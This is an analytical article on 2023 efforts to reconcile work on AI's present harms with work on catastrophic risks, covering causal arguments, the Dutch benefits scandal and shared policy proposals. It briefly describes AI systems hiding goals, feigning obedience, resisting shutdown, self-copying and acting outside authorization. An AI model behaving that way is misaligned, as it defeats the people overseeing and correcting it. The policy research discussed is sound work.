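# Calls in 2023 to reconcile work on AI's present harms with work on its catastrophic risks

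## The two agendas and what it meant to reconcile them

In 2023, essays, open letters and academic commentaries called for reconciling work on AI's present harms with work on its catastrophic risks. They appeared during a public quarrel. Researchers who studied the harm AI systems were already causing, such as discrimination or wrongful automated decisions, complained that talk of human extinction drew attention away from real victims. People who feared that more advanced systems might escape human control answered that a disaster on that scale deserved attention before it happened. A much smaller number of writers thought both kinds of work could proceed together and the people doing them should help one another.

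### What each agenda covers

The present-harm agenda is work on damage that AI systems already do, including bias, surveillance, exploited labour, deepfakes and energy consumption. The research community most associated with it is known as FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) gives the example of the Netherlands' Tax and Customs Administration, which relied on risk profiles that it had created with AI systems. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and demanded large repayments, which pushed them into poverty. This harm has already happened, and the agency responsible is known. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, described such risks as "real and here now, not in a science fiction future".

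The catastrophic-risk agenda aims to prevent advanced AI from causing disasters on the scale of a society or of humanity. Its supporters worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and the route to it they discuss most is humans losing control of AI. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström sets out the reasoning in two premises in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). The first is that engineers can build, perhaps fairly soon, a machine vastly better than any human at the skills needed to take over the world. The second is that unless they take great care over its goals, the machine may end up with goals of its own that it ranks above human welfare.

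Häggström rests the second premise on two further claims. The first is that almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, so an intelligent system need not be benevolent. The second is that almost any final goal gives a system reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, because both help it reach that goal. He grants that none of this amounts to proof. Brauner and Chan describe a more gradual path in which competition pushes organisations to replace expensive human labour, until AI systems run much of a society's production, management and military. If those systems then pursue goals that conflict with human ones, people lose their say in what happens to the world and may be killed.

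The agendas rest on different kinds of evidence, and their supporters also disagree about how likely the risks are. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, call this arguably one of the root disagreements. One group thinks uncontrollable AI agents will eventually be possible, while the other thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in their values. Someone who counts the interests of future generations equally may rank the risks differently from someone who gives priority to the people who are already most burdened, even if they agree on every probability.

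The two agendas are bodies of work rather than beliefs, so a government can fund both without deciding how likely a catastrophe is. A researcher can also contribute to both, as Häggström says he has tried to do for more than a decade.

### Why the usual names mislead

People in the dispute mostly spoke of "AI ethics" and "AI safety", or of "near-term" and "long-term" risk. The first pair confused newcomers such as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took leave from the University of Texas in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. He admitted that only months earlier he had thought the two terms were nearly synonymous. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", which Häggström considers exaggerated but not baseless.

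Aaronson's first guess was a fair reading of the words "safety" and "ethics". Bristow and colleagues point out that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing software is not a safety matter for the people it affects. "Ethics" is no better as a name for work on present harms alone, since much of the motivation for work on catastrophic risks comes from longtermism, a position in moral philosophy that holds, loosely, that people in the far future count as much as people alive now.

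The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are worse. Discrimination and inequality will last well beyond the near term, and calling them near-term can suggest that the people who prioritize them are short-sighted, while "long-term" flatters those who adopt it. "Long-term" may also be inaccurate, since transformative AI could arrive soon. Häggström recalls that the most ambitious forecast of 2020, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, gave a median of three decades until its arrival, and that by 2024 many estimates had dropped to single-digit years. In 2023, Brauner and Chan cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current systems, as expecting AI to broadly surpass human cognitive abilities within five to twenty years. Häggström wants people to stop using "long-term" altogether.

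The terms "present-harm agenda" and "catastrophic-risk agenda" avoid some of these problems, but they still imply that everyone belongs to one of two camps. Bristow and colleagues count many more groups, including security professionals, open-source developers and regulators, and note that many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. The linguist Emily Bender called talk of a "schism" ahistorical.

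### The events of 2023

The dispute was several years old when the pause letter brought it to wide public attention. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Press reports, including Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023), followed about a week later, and by 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. It raised propaganda and lost jobs alongside loss of control, and cited a 2021 critique of large language models by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four published a statement on the letter before the end of March. They and other critics argued that the letter focused on speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing.

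On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released the extinction statement, a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority like pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) includes a line on the need to address harms that people already feel, but the statement itself does not mention them.

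In June, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023) replied on 22 July, in *Nature and the Machines*, that the editors seemed to assume, absurdly, that nobody can worry about two things at once. Both men had led Cambridge research centres that studied catastrophic risks.

The UK government then held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes work on fairness, bias and privacy as urgent, and also warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". According to the UK government, 28 countries backed it, including the United States and China, as did the European Union. Although the declaration addresses both agendas, the work programme at its end covers only "frontier" AI, chiefly meaning the most capable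 general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks.

### Older proposals

The idea of bridging the two agendas predates 2023. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh published "Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI" in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2019. Häggström credits them with stressing the grey areas and continuities between the fields. In 2020, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the division into near-term and long-term blurred several separate differences between research priorities, and that researchers needed a clearer way to describe them. A year later, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued for an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy, in which people back the same measure for different reasons. Häggström also credits Sætra and Danaher's 2023 paper, "Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks", with suggesting that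 the competing perspectives share some ground.

These papers were for specialists, but the blogger Scott Alexander wrote for a larger readership in December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Users had already found ways around its restrictions. He argued that people who wanted less racist AI and people who did not want AI to kill them needed to "get on the same side right away", because the leading companies could not control their systems and so neither group was getting what it wanted.

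### What counts as a reconciling call

A reconciling call is a text or event whose writers or organizers argue that the two agendas can be pursued together and that their supporters should cooperate. Both claims are necessary, because someone can accept that a society can manage two risks at once and still not want to work with the other agenda's supporters. The writers or organizers may think one agenda far more important, provided they would still keep some work devoted to the other.

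That proviso rules out the view that work on present harms should come first and will take care of the catastrophic risks too. Blake Richards and colleagues took roughly this view in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema in July 2023, arguing that a renewed focus on present concerns could also "serve to contravene longer-term existential risks". They pointed out that AI built into nuclear strike technology is more likely to cause a disaster if it is flawed and not very intelligent. That may be so, but on this view people who study loss of control have nothing distinctive to contribute, and reconciliation just means that they switch to working on present harms. The view also depends on every serious catastrophic risk having some present-day counterpart. That is doubtful for the case Häggström finds especially frightening, in which a system hides its goals until it is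 strong enough to act on them.

One can also argue the reverse, that catastrophic risk includes every other harm, so a programme against the worst outcome takes care of the lesser ones. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, came near this view when he defended the extinction statement. According to TIME, he wrote that near-term and long-term risks were both within its scope, and that the choice was "yes/and" rather than "either/or". He did not say that preventing extinction would cure bias, and he called it reckless to ignore present harms. He was clearly saying that the two agendas were compatible, but less clearly offering to cooperate, since he was telling critics that a statement already written and signed had room for their concerns.

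Accelerationists think both worries are exaggerated. They mainly fear that excessive caution will slow or halt progress that would benefit everyone. Häggström places the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun in this group. Accelerationists would rather see less work on both agendas, so they have no reason to reconcile them.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) is harder to judge against the definition. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan published it the day after the extinction statement. They write that present risks "should be our priority", and ask why anyone would trust society to handle future AI if it will not do the hard work on the AI it already has. Their position resembles that of Richards and colleagues, but they do not promise that the rest will follow. They think extreme risks "should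 be part of that conversation, but they should not dominate it". This leaves a secondary place for work on catastrophic risk, which is enough to meet the first half of the definition. They offer less on the second half, because they appeal more to the public, and its right to decide what future it wants with AI, than to the people who had signed the statement. The essay therefore falls just outside the definition, though a reader who gives compatibility more weight than cooperation could reasonably include it.

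Lazar came closer in July with Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former White House science adviser, in a piece for *Science*. Brauner and Chan wrote their piece after volunteering to collect signatures for the extinction statement. Two of the other calls came from organisations concerned with catastrophic risks: a Center for AI Safety paper on existing policy proposals, and a post by Jason Hausenloy for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. Encode Justice, a youth organisation that began by campaigning against biased algorithms, wrote a joint letter with the Future of Life Institute. The table leaves out Price and Connelly, who defend attention to extinction risk more than they propose joint work.

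| Date in 2023 | Author | Usual community | Venue | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Center for AI Safety | Catastrophic risk | Its own website | Existing policy proposals address both |
| July | Hausenloy | Catastrophic risk | Simon Institute blog | Policy can reduce both at once |
| July | Lazar and Nelson | Philosophy and public-interest technology policy | *Science* | Safety needs a sociotechnical approach |
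| 10 August | Brauner and Chan | Catastrophic risk | *TIME* | The harms share root causes |
| August (accepted) | Sætra and Danaher | Academic AI ethics and law | *AI and Ethics* | Ordinary risk management can handle both |
| 25 October | Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute | Present harm; catastrophic risk | Joint open letter | Three US policies would address both |
| December | Bristow and colleagues | No single camp | Preprint | The two-camp picture is false |

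## The argument from common causes and common opponents

Brauner and Chan made the most explicit case that AI's present and catastrophic harms have the same causes. They had helped draft the extinction statement, and the complaint they heard most often afterwards was that it distracted people from harms AI was already causing. In August 2023 they replied that the two problems "share a common core", and that treating them as rivals made the causes harder to fix. Five months earlier, Gideon Futerman had made a more political argument in *We are fighting a shared battle*. He thought the unchecked power of AI companies lay behind both kinds of harm, so people worried about either should join forces against the companies.

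### The causal argument

Brauner and Chan wrote for a general magazine and did not number their premises, but their reasoning has four steps:

1. Designers do not know how to build AI systems that reliably do what they intend.
2. Competition and weak accountability lead organisations to deploy systems without enough safety checks.
3. Both causes are already doing damage, and they will do more as systems become more capable and more widespread.
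4. Work on these causes therefore helps with present harms and with catastrophic risks.

Their evidence for the claim about design is a hospital algorithm that discriminated against Black patients. Their example of competitive pressure is Microsoft's rushed release of its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. They also cite the Dutch tax authority, which automated decisions in the name of efficiency. They expect similar pressures to favour general systems over narrow ones, which may be easier to control, and to favour systems with more freedom to act on their own. A design mistake in such a system could do far more damage than one in a hospital's scoring software.

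They claim only that the causes contribute to "many instances" of harm, and they accept that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. Some present harms have little to do with faulty design. For example, a government that buys facial recognition to track dissidents may get a system that does exactly what it wanted.

### The hospital algorithm

Many American health systems run programmes that offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use algorithms to help choose who gets them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used. By industry estimates, such tools are used to score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

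The researchers used 2013 to 2015 records from a large academic hospital to compare 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. Besides the commercial algorithm's output, which is usually all that outsiders can see, they had its inputs, its objective and the patients' later health and costs. They could therefore look for the cause of a disparity as well as measure it.

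The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score for the next. The hospital automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. For anyone above the 55th, it asked their doctor to consider whether the programme would help.

If the scores captured need equally well for both groups, Black and White patients with the same score would be equally sick on average. Writing H for a patient's state of health and R for the risk score, an unbiased algorithm would satisfy

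E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White],

where E stands for the average among patients of that race with that score. The hospital's algorithm failed this test. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same score.

The problem arose because the developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need but trained the algorithm to predict the cost of each patient's care. Sicker people generally need more expensive treatment, and cost looks like a good stand-in for need by some measures of accuracy. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, and the algorithm gave them lower scores. Across the whole sample, Black patients had almost 60 percent more active illnesses than White patients, yet their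 care cost only about 12 percent more. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) treats the case as an example of label bias, an error in the quantity that a model learns to predict. The remedy is to train the model on a more direct measure of medical need, which makes its selection of patients more accurate and fairer.

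### Whether losing control is the same failure

The hospital's developers had given their algorithm a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what they wanted. Developers of far more capable systems will face the same difficulty, because nobody can write down everything people care about in a form a computer can optimise. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues write in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) that no one yet knows how to reliably align AI behaviour with complex values, and that several research breakthroughs are needed.

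More capability would not have helped the hospital either. A better predictor of costs would have reproduced the gap in spending more accurately, and people might have trusted it more because it was accurate. This is the example's strongest support for the claim that design failures grow with capability. Computer scientists have also proved, for a simplified model, that optimising an incomplete proxy hard enough can leave people worse off.

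In other respects, the hospital algorithm is unlike the systems that people have in mind when they fear losing control of AI. It could only produce a score, made no plans, and did not resist being changed. The systems they fear would act in the world over long periods and would benefit from avoiding shutdown.

Checking such a system would also be much harder, because an auditor could not assume that the evidence was independent of the system. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the risk scores with diagnoses and laboratory results, which the algorithm could not alter. Bengio and colleagues warn that future systems might learn to feign obedience, or to exploit weaknesses in their safety objectives and shutdown mechanisms, though in 2023 they said researchers had seen these failures only in theoretical models.

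The mistake also occurs in a different place in each case. The hospital algorithm predicted costs, as its developers had trained it to. Their mistake was to pick costs, and choosing a better objective solves that problem. A more capable system could go wrong even if its developers picked the right objective, because it might learn some other goal that happened to produce good results during training.

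A biased proxy and a loss of control are the same failure only in the very general sense that a system did not do what people wanted, which is true of most faulty software. The resemblance still matters, because in both cases good results on the developers' own measure can hide the harm. By 2026, AI agents had also acted outside their authorization on real systems, so part of what people had called a future risk had become a present one. These incidents connect the two agendas better than the hospital algorithm does, because they have already happened and they concern control.

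Someone who works on discrimination might raise a different objection to Brauner and Chan's diagnosis, that it treats a social problem as a technical one. In the stereotypes that Bristow and colleagues describe, ethics researchers see the root of AI's harms as social, while people worried about control see it as technical. The stereotypes exaggerate, but the disagreement matters here because predicting illness instead of cost would put more Black patients in the programme without correcting the unequal access to care that caused the bias. Brauner and Chan do mention institutional racism, but by classing the case as a failure to make systems behave as intended, they treat the racism as a flaw in the data. Bristow and colleagues similarly worry that "misalignment" can be a euphemism when a biased decision affects someone's job prospects or criminal record.

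### The Dutch benefits scandal

The Dutch case is better evidence about accountability than about design. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) traces it to 2013, when the tax authority adopted an algorithm that scored applications for childcare benefits by their risk of being inaccurate. Lacking Dutch citizenship raised an applicant's score. When the algorithm selected a family, officials suspended the family's benefits and investigated. The officials could not see what information had produced the score, and parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

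The authority also had a financial incentive to take money from alleged fraudsters whether or not the accusations were correct, because it had to prove that its data-driven methods were efficient by seizing enough to cover the cost of the operation. It had not assessed the risks to human rights before it started using the algorithm, and oversight was too fragmented to stop it.

All this supports the claim that weak accountability causes harm, but it fits the rest of Brauner and Chan's argument less well. A tax authority has no commercial rivals, so competition had little to do with the pressure, which came from a need to recover costs. The discrimination was also not simply a failure to carry out the designers' intentions, because someone had chosen to make citizenship a risk factor. Making AI systems follow their designers' intentions more exactly would not have protected these families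 from designers who thought foreigners were more likely to cheat.

The algorithm was also only one part of the scandal, as Amnesty International points out. Under the rules, a missing signature or a late payment could lead to an accusation of fraud and a demand for immediate payment of a large sum. The same rules would probably still have ruined many families if officials had picked them at random, though fewer of the victims would have lacked Dutch citizenship. Brauner and Chan's one-sentence summary attributes the wrongful accusations to AI risk profiles and omits the role of the rules.

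The Dutch case also complicates the idea that harm grows with capability. The model was primitive compared with anything the leading companies were building in 2023. It did great damage because officials used it in decisions with severe consequences and gave families no effective way to challenge those decisions. The harm depended on how much authority people gave the system, and an organisation can give a great deal of authority even to a bad system.

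But the authority people give AI systems matters for catastrophic risk too. Bengio and colleagues argue that AI systems will not need to plot for influence if people hand it over, and warn that competition might force organisations to cut back on expensive human checking. Brauner and Chan describe much the same gradual path. Dutch officials who acted on scores they could not explain had already given up some of that checking. This handover of authority seems to be the strongest link between the two agendas in the causal argument, and it does not depend on how soon anyone builds AI that outthinks humans.

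The Dutch scandal became public in 2018, five years after the tax authority adopted the algorithm, and brought down the government in 2021. According to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*, agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia went on using AI to look for benefit fraud, with algorithms that appeared to flag certain groups disproportionately. One Danish model uses nationality as a factor in identifying people who have moved abroad while still claiming benefits. Fortune (2024) reported Amnesty's finding that 90 percent of the cases opened because of this model involved no fraud. The model therefore led officials to investigate many innocent people, though the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often other investigations find no fraud. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling,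 citing discrimination risks.

A catastrophe would not leave time for this sort of correction. A parliament can investigate wrongful accusations of fraud and a government can compensate the families, however inadequately, but nobody could hold a company to account for human extinction. For the worst risks, accountability has to come beforehand, through tests that a developer must pass or permission that it must obtain. Public inquiries and compensation would help against extinction mainly by making companies more careful in the meantime.

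### Whether a shared cause means a shared cure

*Managing AI Risks*, published in October 2023, reached the same conclusion as Brauner and Chan. Its 24 authors included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computing. The paper is mostly about extreme risks from advanced systems, but it states in one paragraph that it is vital both to address ongoing harms and to anticipate emerging ones. It says this is "*not* a question of either/or" because present and emerging risks often share "similar mechanisms, patterns, and solutions".

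The distinguished names give the claim authority but add no new evidence. Bengio and colleagues cite Brauner and Chan's essay for it, and Brauner also co-wrote their paper. Bristow and colleagues cite the essay too, when they list competitive pressure, limited accountability and the difficulty of control among the concerns both communities share. Such agreement is useful for building a coalition, but several of the best-known statements of the shared-causes argument rely on this one magazine article and its handful of examples.

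The part of the claim about solutions needs the most support. Brauner and Chan compare AI to the climate, where societies must deal with air pollution and natural disasters now while preventing more extreme weather later. The comparison is good, and it also shows that problems with the same cause can need different solutions. Burning coal produces both soot and carbon dioxide. Filters on a power station's chimney catch most of the soot but not the carbon dioxide, whereas closing the power station deals with both. A solution is more likely to help with several harms if it acts near their common cause than if it acts close to one of them.

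Retraining the hospital algorithm to predict illness helps the patients, which is reason enough to do it, but it doesn't help anyone keep control of an autonomous agent. Requiring outside examination of a system before it gains power over people would address the problem closer to its cause. Most of Brauner and Chan's four proposed interventions, which include independent audits and human oversight of critical decisions, are of this kind. The argument that shared causes have shared cures is therefore much stronger for accountability than for technical design.

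Even the right kind of measure can miss one of its targets. Bengio and colleagues want the most pressing scrutiny to fall on a small number of systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and want governments to avoid "undue bureaucratic hurdles" for small and predictable models. Those priorities make sense for someone worried mainly about loss of control. But neither the hospital's algorithm nor the tax authority's was close to a frontier system, so a government could follow the paper's priorities and still overlook both of the examples Brauner and Chan used to show that the harms were connected.

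The paper's research proposals are broader. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Its list of open problems includes reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations that AI will affect, as well as finding better ways to oversee systems that may try to deceive their testers. A funder could spend that money on both kinds of work, but their shared cause does not determine how to divide it.

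### AI companies as the common opponent

Futerman's argument avoids some of these difficulties because it does not depend on a biased algorithm and an uncontrollable agent being technically alike. On 16 March 2023, six days before the date on the pause letter, he posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Many of the forum's readers cared about existential risk, and he asked them to ally with researchers they often argued with.

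Futerman argues that both kinds of harm stem from AI companies' power to make decisions that affect enormous numbers of people without any oversight. He thinks this holds whether current AI is close to superintelligence or is a "stochastic parrot", a critical term for a language model that strings words together without understanding them. If AI is only a parrot, grand claims about future machines give companies an excuse for the ordinary harms their products do. If superintelligence is near, the companies are risking everyone's lives. In both cases a few firms, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, are taking risks that everyone else has to live with.

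He therefore proposed a political coalition that would try to slow or halt research towards the most powerful systems, reduce hype and bring in public scrutiny, using tools such as competition law and copyright suits. He thought ethics researchers had been better at countering hype, while the other side's concern, the prospect of extinction, could give a campaign urgency. He was encouraged by his own field, solar geoengineering, which studies ways to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. He credited smaller and poorer coalitions there with halting the technology's development for at least a decade.

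Commenters on the forum objected the same day. David Mathers pointed out that if superintelligence is not coming, the expected harm from AI companies is much smaller, and the benefits of their products may well outweigh it. Wind farms harm wildlife, but that does not make them bad overall. Futerman replied that even unintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance if someone connected it to nuclear command systems, and that he was addressing people who already thought the risks were too high. Mathers was more persuasive about nuclear weapons, since that danger is a reason to keep AI out of nuclear command but gives little reason to oppose AI companies in general. Futerman's other reply is fair, but it makes the coalition narrower than it first appears. The coalition suits people who want less AI development, but someone who wants a fairer hospital algorithm may be happy for hospitals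 to use more algorithms.

Another commenter, Keller Scholl, doubted that the companies were the only opponent. He argued that the United States and China both treat progress in AI as a core national interest, and that persuading two rival powers to give up a militarily useful technology would be unprecedented. Futerman answered that private companies, not armies, were developing the most powerful models, and that governments might come to see those companies as a challenge to their own power. That may be right about the most advanced models, but in the Dutch scandal the organisation abusing its power was a tax authority, and a campaign against OpenAI and DeepMind would have done very little for the families affected.

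### Who gains from talk of extinction

A more awkward objection from critics of the catastrophic-risk agenda was that talk of extinction helps the companies Futerman wanted to fight. Bristow and colleagues collect several reasons why it might. Warning that a product might end humanity makes it sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. Such warnings also give executives a leading role in debates about regulation, and could lead to rules so burdensome that only large firms can follow them. Finally, they let a company call for the regulation of hypothetical future systems while avoiding questions about copyright or surveillance in the ones it already sells.

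The extinction statement was an obvious example for these critics, because the heads of three leading AI companies had signed it. Brauner and Chan replied that most signatories, including themselves, were academics who did not work for industry. This is a good answer to the charge that the statement was an industry ploy, but a weaker one to Bristow and colleagues, who are concerned with effects and think academics can promote corporate interests without intending to. A professor's signature may even help a company more than its own chief executive's, because it makes the warning look independent.

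Still, whether a warning benefits someone has no bearing on whether it is true. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but the danger is real. The claim that regulation would favour the biggest firms is also disputed. Bengio told TIME in October that this was a "completely false argument" against licensing, because the burden would fall only on companies developing the largest and most capable models. He thought the real danger was that companies would influence legislation to make it too weak. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, said that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of new cafés and restaurants open every year.

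Russell's comparison does not help much, because opening a café, unlike building a leading AI model, does not require a billion-dollar supercomputer. Bengio's answer should reassure small firms that do not plan to build the largest models, but not a firm that wants to compete with the leaders and cannot afford a licence. Neither reply addresses the complaint that rules for the most advanced systems may not cover a company's ordinary products.

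According to Bristow and colleagues, some ethics researchers make the fairly modest request that the other side acknowledge that talking about existential risk benefits technology companies, and so partly enables the harms those companies cause, whether or not the risk is real. Brauner and Chan did not say this in TIME, although they complained that private companies get to decide which risks are acceptable. Futerman had come closer when he warned that hype of any kind makes the companies more powerful. But in March he had named OpenAI and DeepMind as the main opponents, and by the end of May the heads of both had signed the same one-sentence statement as many of the people he hoped to recruit against them.

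## The argument that the same rules would serve both

One rule can reduce two harms even if they have different causes. A lower speed limit prevents some crashes and saves some fuel, and people can vote for it without agreeing which matters more. In 2023 several organisations argued similarly that rules against today's biased or carelessly built AI systems would also make a later catastrophe less likely. This argument is easier to check than a claim about root causes, because a reader can examine whom each rule would bind and what it would require of them.

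### The proposals of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (12 April 2023) sets out what governments could do during the six months requested in the pause letter. It recommends third-party audits, controls on access to computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm, measures against model leaks, funding for technical safety research, and standards for identifying AI-generated content. Its introduction starts with misinformation and discrimination, then turns to weapons and loss of control.

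The next day, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, published its own brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Gebru, Hanna and colleagues, 2023). It addressed a gap in the EU's draft AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 attached most duties to particular high-risk uses, so the developer of a model with no particular use would have escaped them. The brief discusses discrimination, privacy and corporate responsibility, and does not mention extinction or loss of control.

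People worried about catastrophe nevertheless found it useful. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* endorses three measures in a single page. Two of them, liability and scrutiny of how developers build their models, come with quotations from the AI Now brief. The third, human oversight, comes from the draft AI Act. The page is undated but must be later than the brief it quotes. Endorsing the other side's existing proposals was a better offer of cooperation than asking it to adopt new ones, though the Center argued for each measure in only a few sentences.

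In August, Brauner and Chan proposed four interventions: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and a shift of funding from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its social effects. The last of the four texts, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), was a letter sent to eight members of Congress on 25 October. The letter supported federal licences for AI. It also called for a federal body to run the scheme, modelled on the agency that regulates car safety; international rules negotiated with China and with countries that do not build advanced AI but will face its risks; and more say in AI policy for civil society, academics and the public, so that industry would not dominate it.

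### Liability

Someone harmed by a company's product must usually prove that the company was careless to get compensation, which is difficult when even the developer cannot explain why a system behaved as it did. The Future of Life Institute therefore asked for strict liability, which removes that requirement, for general-purpose systems and any system likely to perform functions that affect people's rights or wellbeing. If the developer had authorised the harmful use, victims could also recover the full sum from either the developer or the organisation using the system. A job applicant rejected by biased software would then not have to work out which of the two had caused the bias.

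Gebru and colleagues had a narrower aim. The EU's member governments had proposed letting a developer avoid its duties by ruling out high-risk uses in the model's instructions, as long as it had no good reason to expect misuse. In their brief, they compare such disclaimers to privacy notices, which rarely inform anyone, and object that the disclaimers would shift responsibility to smaller firms that cannot inspect the model. The Center for AI Safety presents the brief as a call for better liability law in general, which is a little broader than its actual argument. Still, all three organisations wanted the original developer to be held responsible for its choices.

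Liability has a different weakness for each agenda. Suppose an accident has probability p and does damage H, victims succeed in claiming compensation with probability q, and the company can pay at most A. The company then expects to pay

p × q × min(H, A),

while society expects to lose p × H. With a biased hiring tool, the weak point is q, because rejected applicants rarely learn that software scored them and few would sue over one lost interview. With a catastrophe it is A. If a company could pay $100 billion and a disaster cost $10 trillion, the company would bear 1 percent of the damage even if every victim won in court. People working on discrimination would therefore insist on notice to applicants and affordable lawsuits. People working on catastrophic risks would want a check before the accident as well, such as a licence or compulsory insurance.

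### Independent audits

In an audit, an outsider examines a system, or how the company built it, and reports the findings. In 2023 American organisations could follow a voluntary federal framework for AI risks, but the Future of Life Institute complained that the framework let them "accept" the risks they created for everyone else. The institute wanted accredited auditors to certify a system before deployment if it was general-purpose, was trained with a great deal of computing power, or was intended for a use that could affect people's rights or wellbeing. This requirement would have covered both a bank's credit-scoring software and the successor to GPT-4.

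Brauner and Chan pointed out that auditors had already found bias in facial recognition. They thought auditors could also catch systems that subvert human control or copy themselves without permission.

However, a bad audit can give false comfort. Gebru and colleagues warned that narrow tests could become a "superficial checkbox exercise". A facial recognition system can be accurate on a test set overall but much less accurate for racial and gender minorities. Researchers had few agreed tests for newer systems such as language models, so the brief recommends that regulators consult civil society and independent researchers before setting any. Someone worried about catastrophic misuse could accept all of this and still want quite different tests, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen.

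### Transparency

The Center for AI Safety expected rules on training data to serve both agendas. Such rules can help combat bias and can stop companies profiting from copyrighted work without paying the people who made it. For catastrophic risks, the Center suggests that scrutiny of data may prevent harms from "goal misspecification", or giving a system the wrong objective. This argument is weak, because scrutiny might have exposed the hospital algorithm's proxy but not a goal that a system picked up from data that looked harmless. The Center adds that checks on data would slow research on more capable systems, which would benefit people who fear those systems but would not make hiring software fairer.

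The Future of Life Institute proposed other kinds of disclosure. Companies would tell people when they were talking to a chatbot, and national agencies would require records of safety incidents, such as a wrongful arrest caused by a facial recognition error. An incident register could plausibly serve both agendas, since the same office could log wrongful arrests and cases of AI agents ignoring their instructions.

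The two sides would disagree more about who should see the information. A family that has lost its benefits needs to know why, in enough detail to appeal, so secrecy would defeat much of the purpose. A report on how a model might help someone make a nerve agent is safer if fewer people see it, so people working on catastrophic risks could accept confidential reports to a government office.

### Human oversight

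Human oversight means that a person can check, override or stop what a system does. The Center for AI Safety thought this would help people notice biased decisions and false information, and let them "detect and disable" hazardous systems before they did damage. Brauner and Chan wanted meaningful oversight of critical decisions, and thought society should avoid some uses altogether, such as lethal autonomous weapons.

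Both agendas can easily endorse human oversight because the phrase leaves open what the overseer needs, which differs between the two. A caseworker reviewing an accusation of fraud needs time, the reasons behind the score, and the authority to disagree with it. Without them the review is a formality, as it was for Dutch officials who could not see what had produced a family's score. An engineer supervising an AI agent that takes thousands of actions an hour cannot review each one, so giving caseworkers more time would not help her. She needs automatic monitoring, limits on what the agent can reach, and a way to shut it down that it cannot disable. A better shutdown mechanism, in turn, would not help a family accused of fraud.

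### Licensing

Companies can usually deploy AI systems without permission, but a licensing scheme would require them to obtain it first. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute supported such a scheme, similar to one Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. The scheme would cover general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems, with the strictest examination for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would look for bias and manipulation as well as loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. The developer of an advanced system would have to show that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

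In April, the Future of Life Institute had already asked governments to require an earlier check, a risk assessment before a company could use large amounts of computing power. The timing matters if a model could do damage during development, or if someone could steal it before its release. It matters much less for a hiring tool, which cannot reject anyone until an employer uses it.

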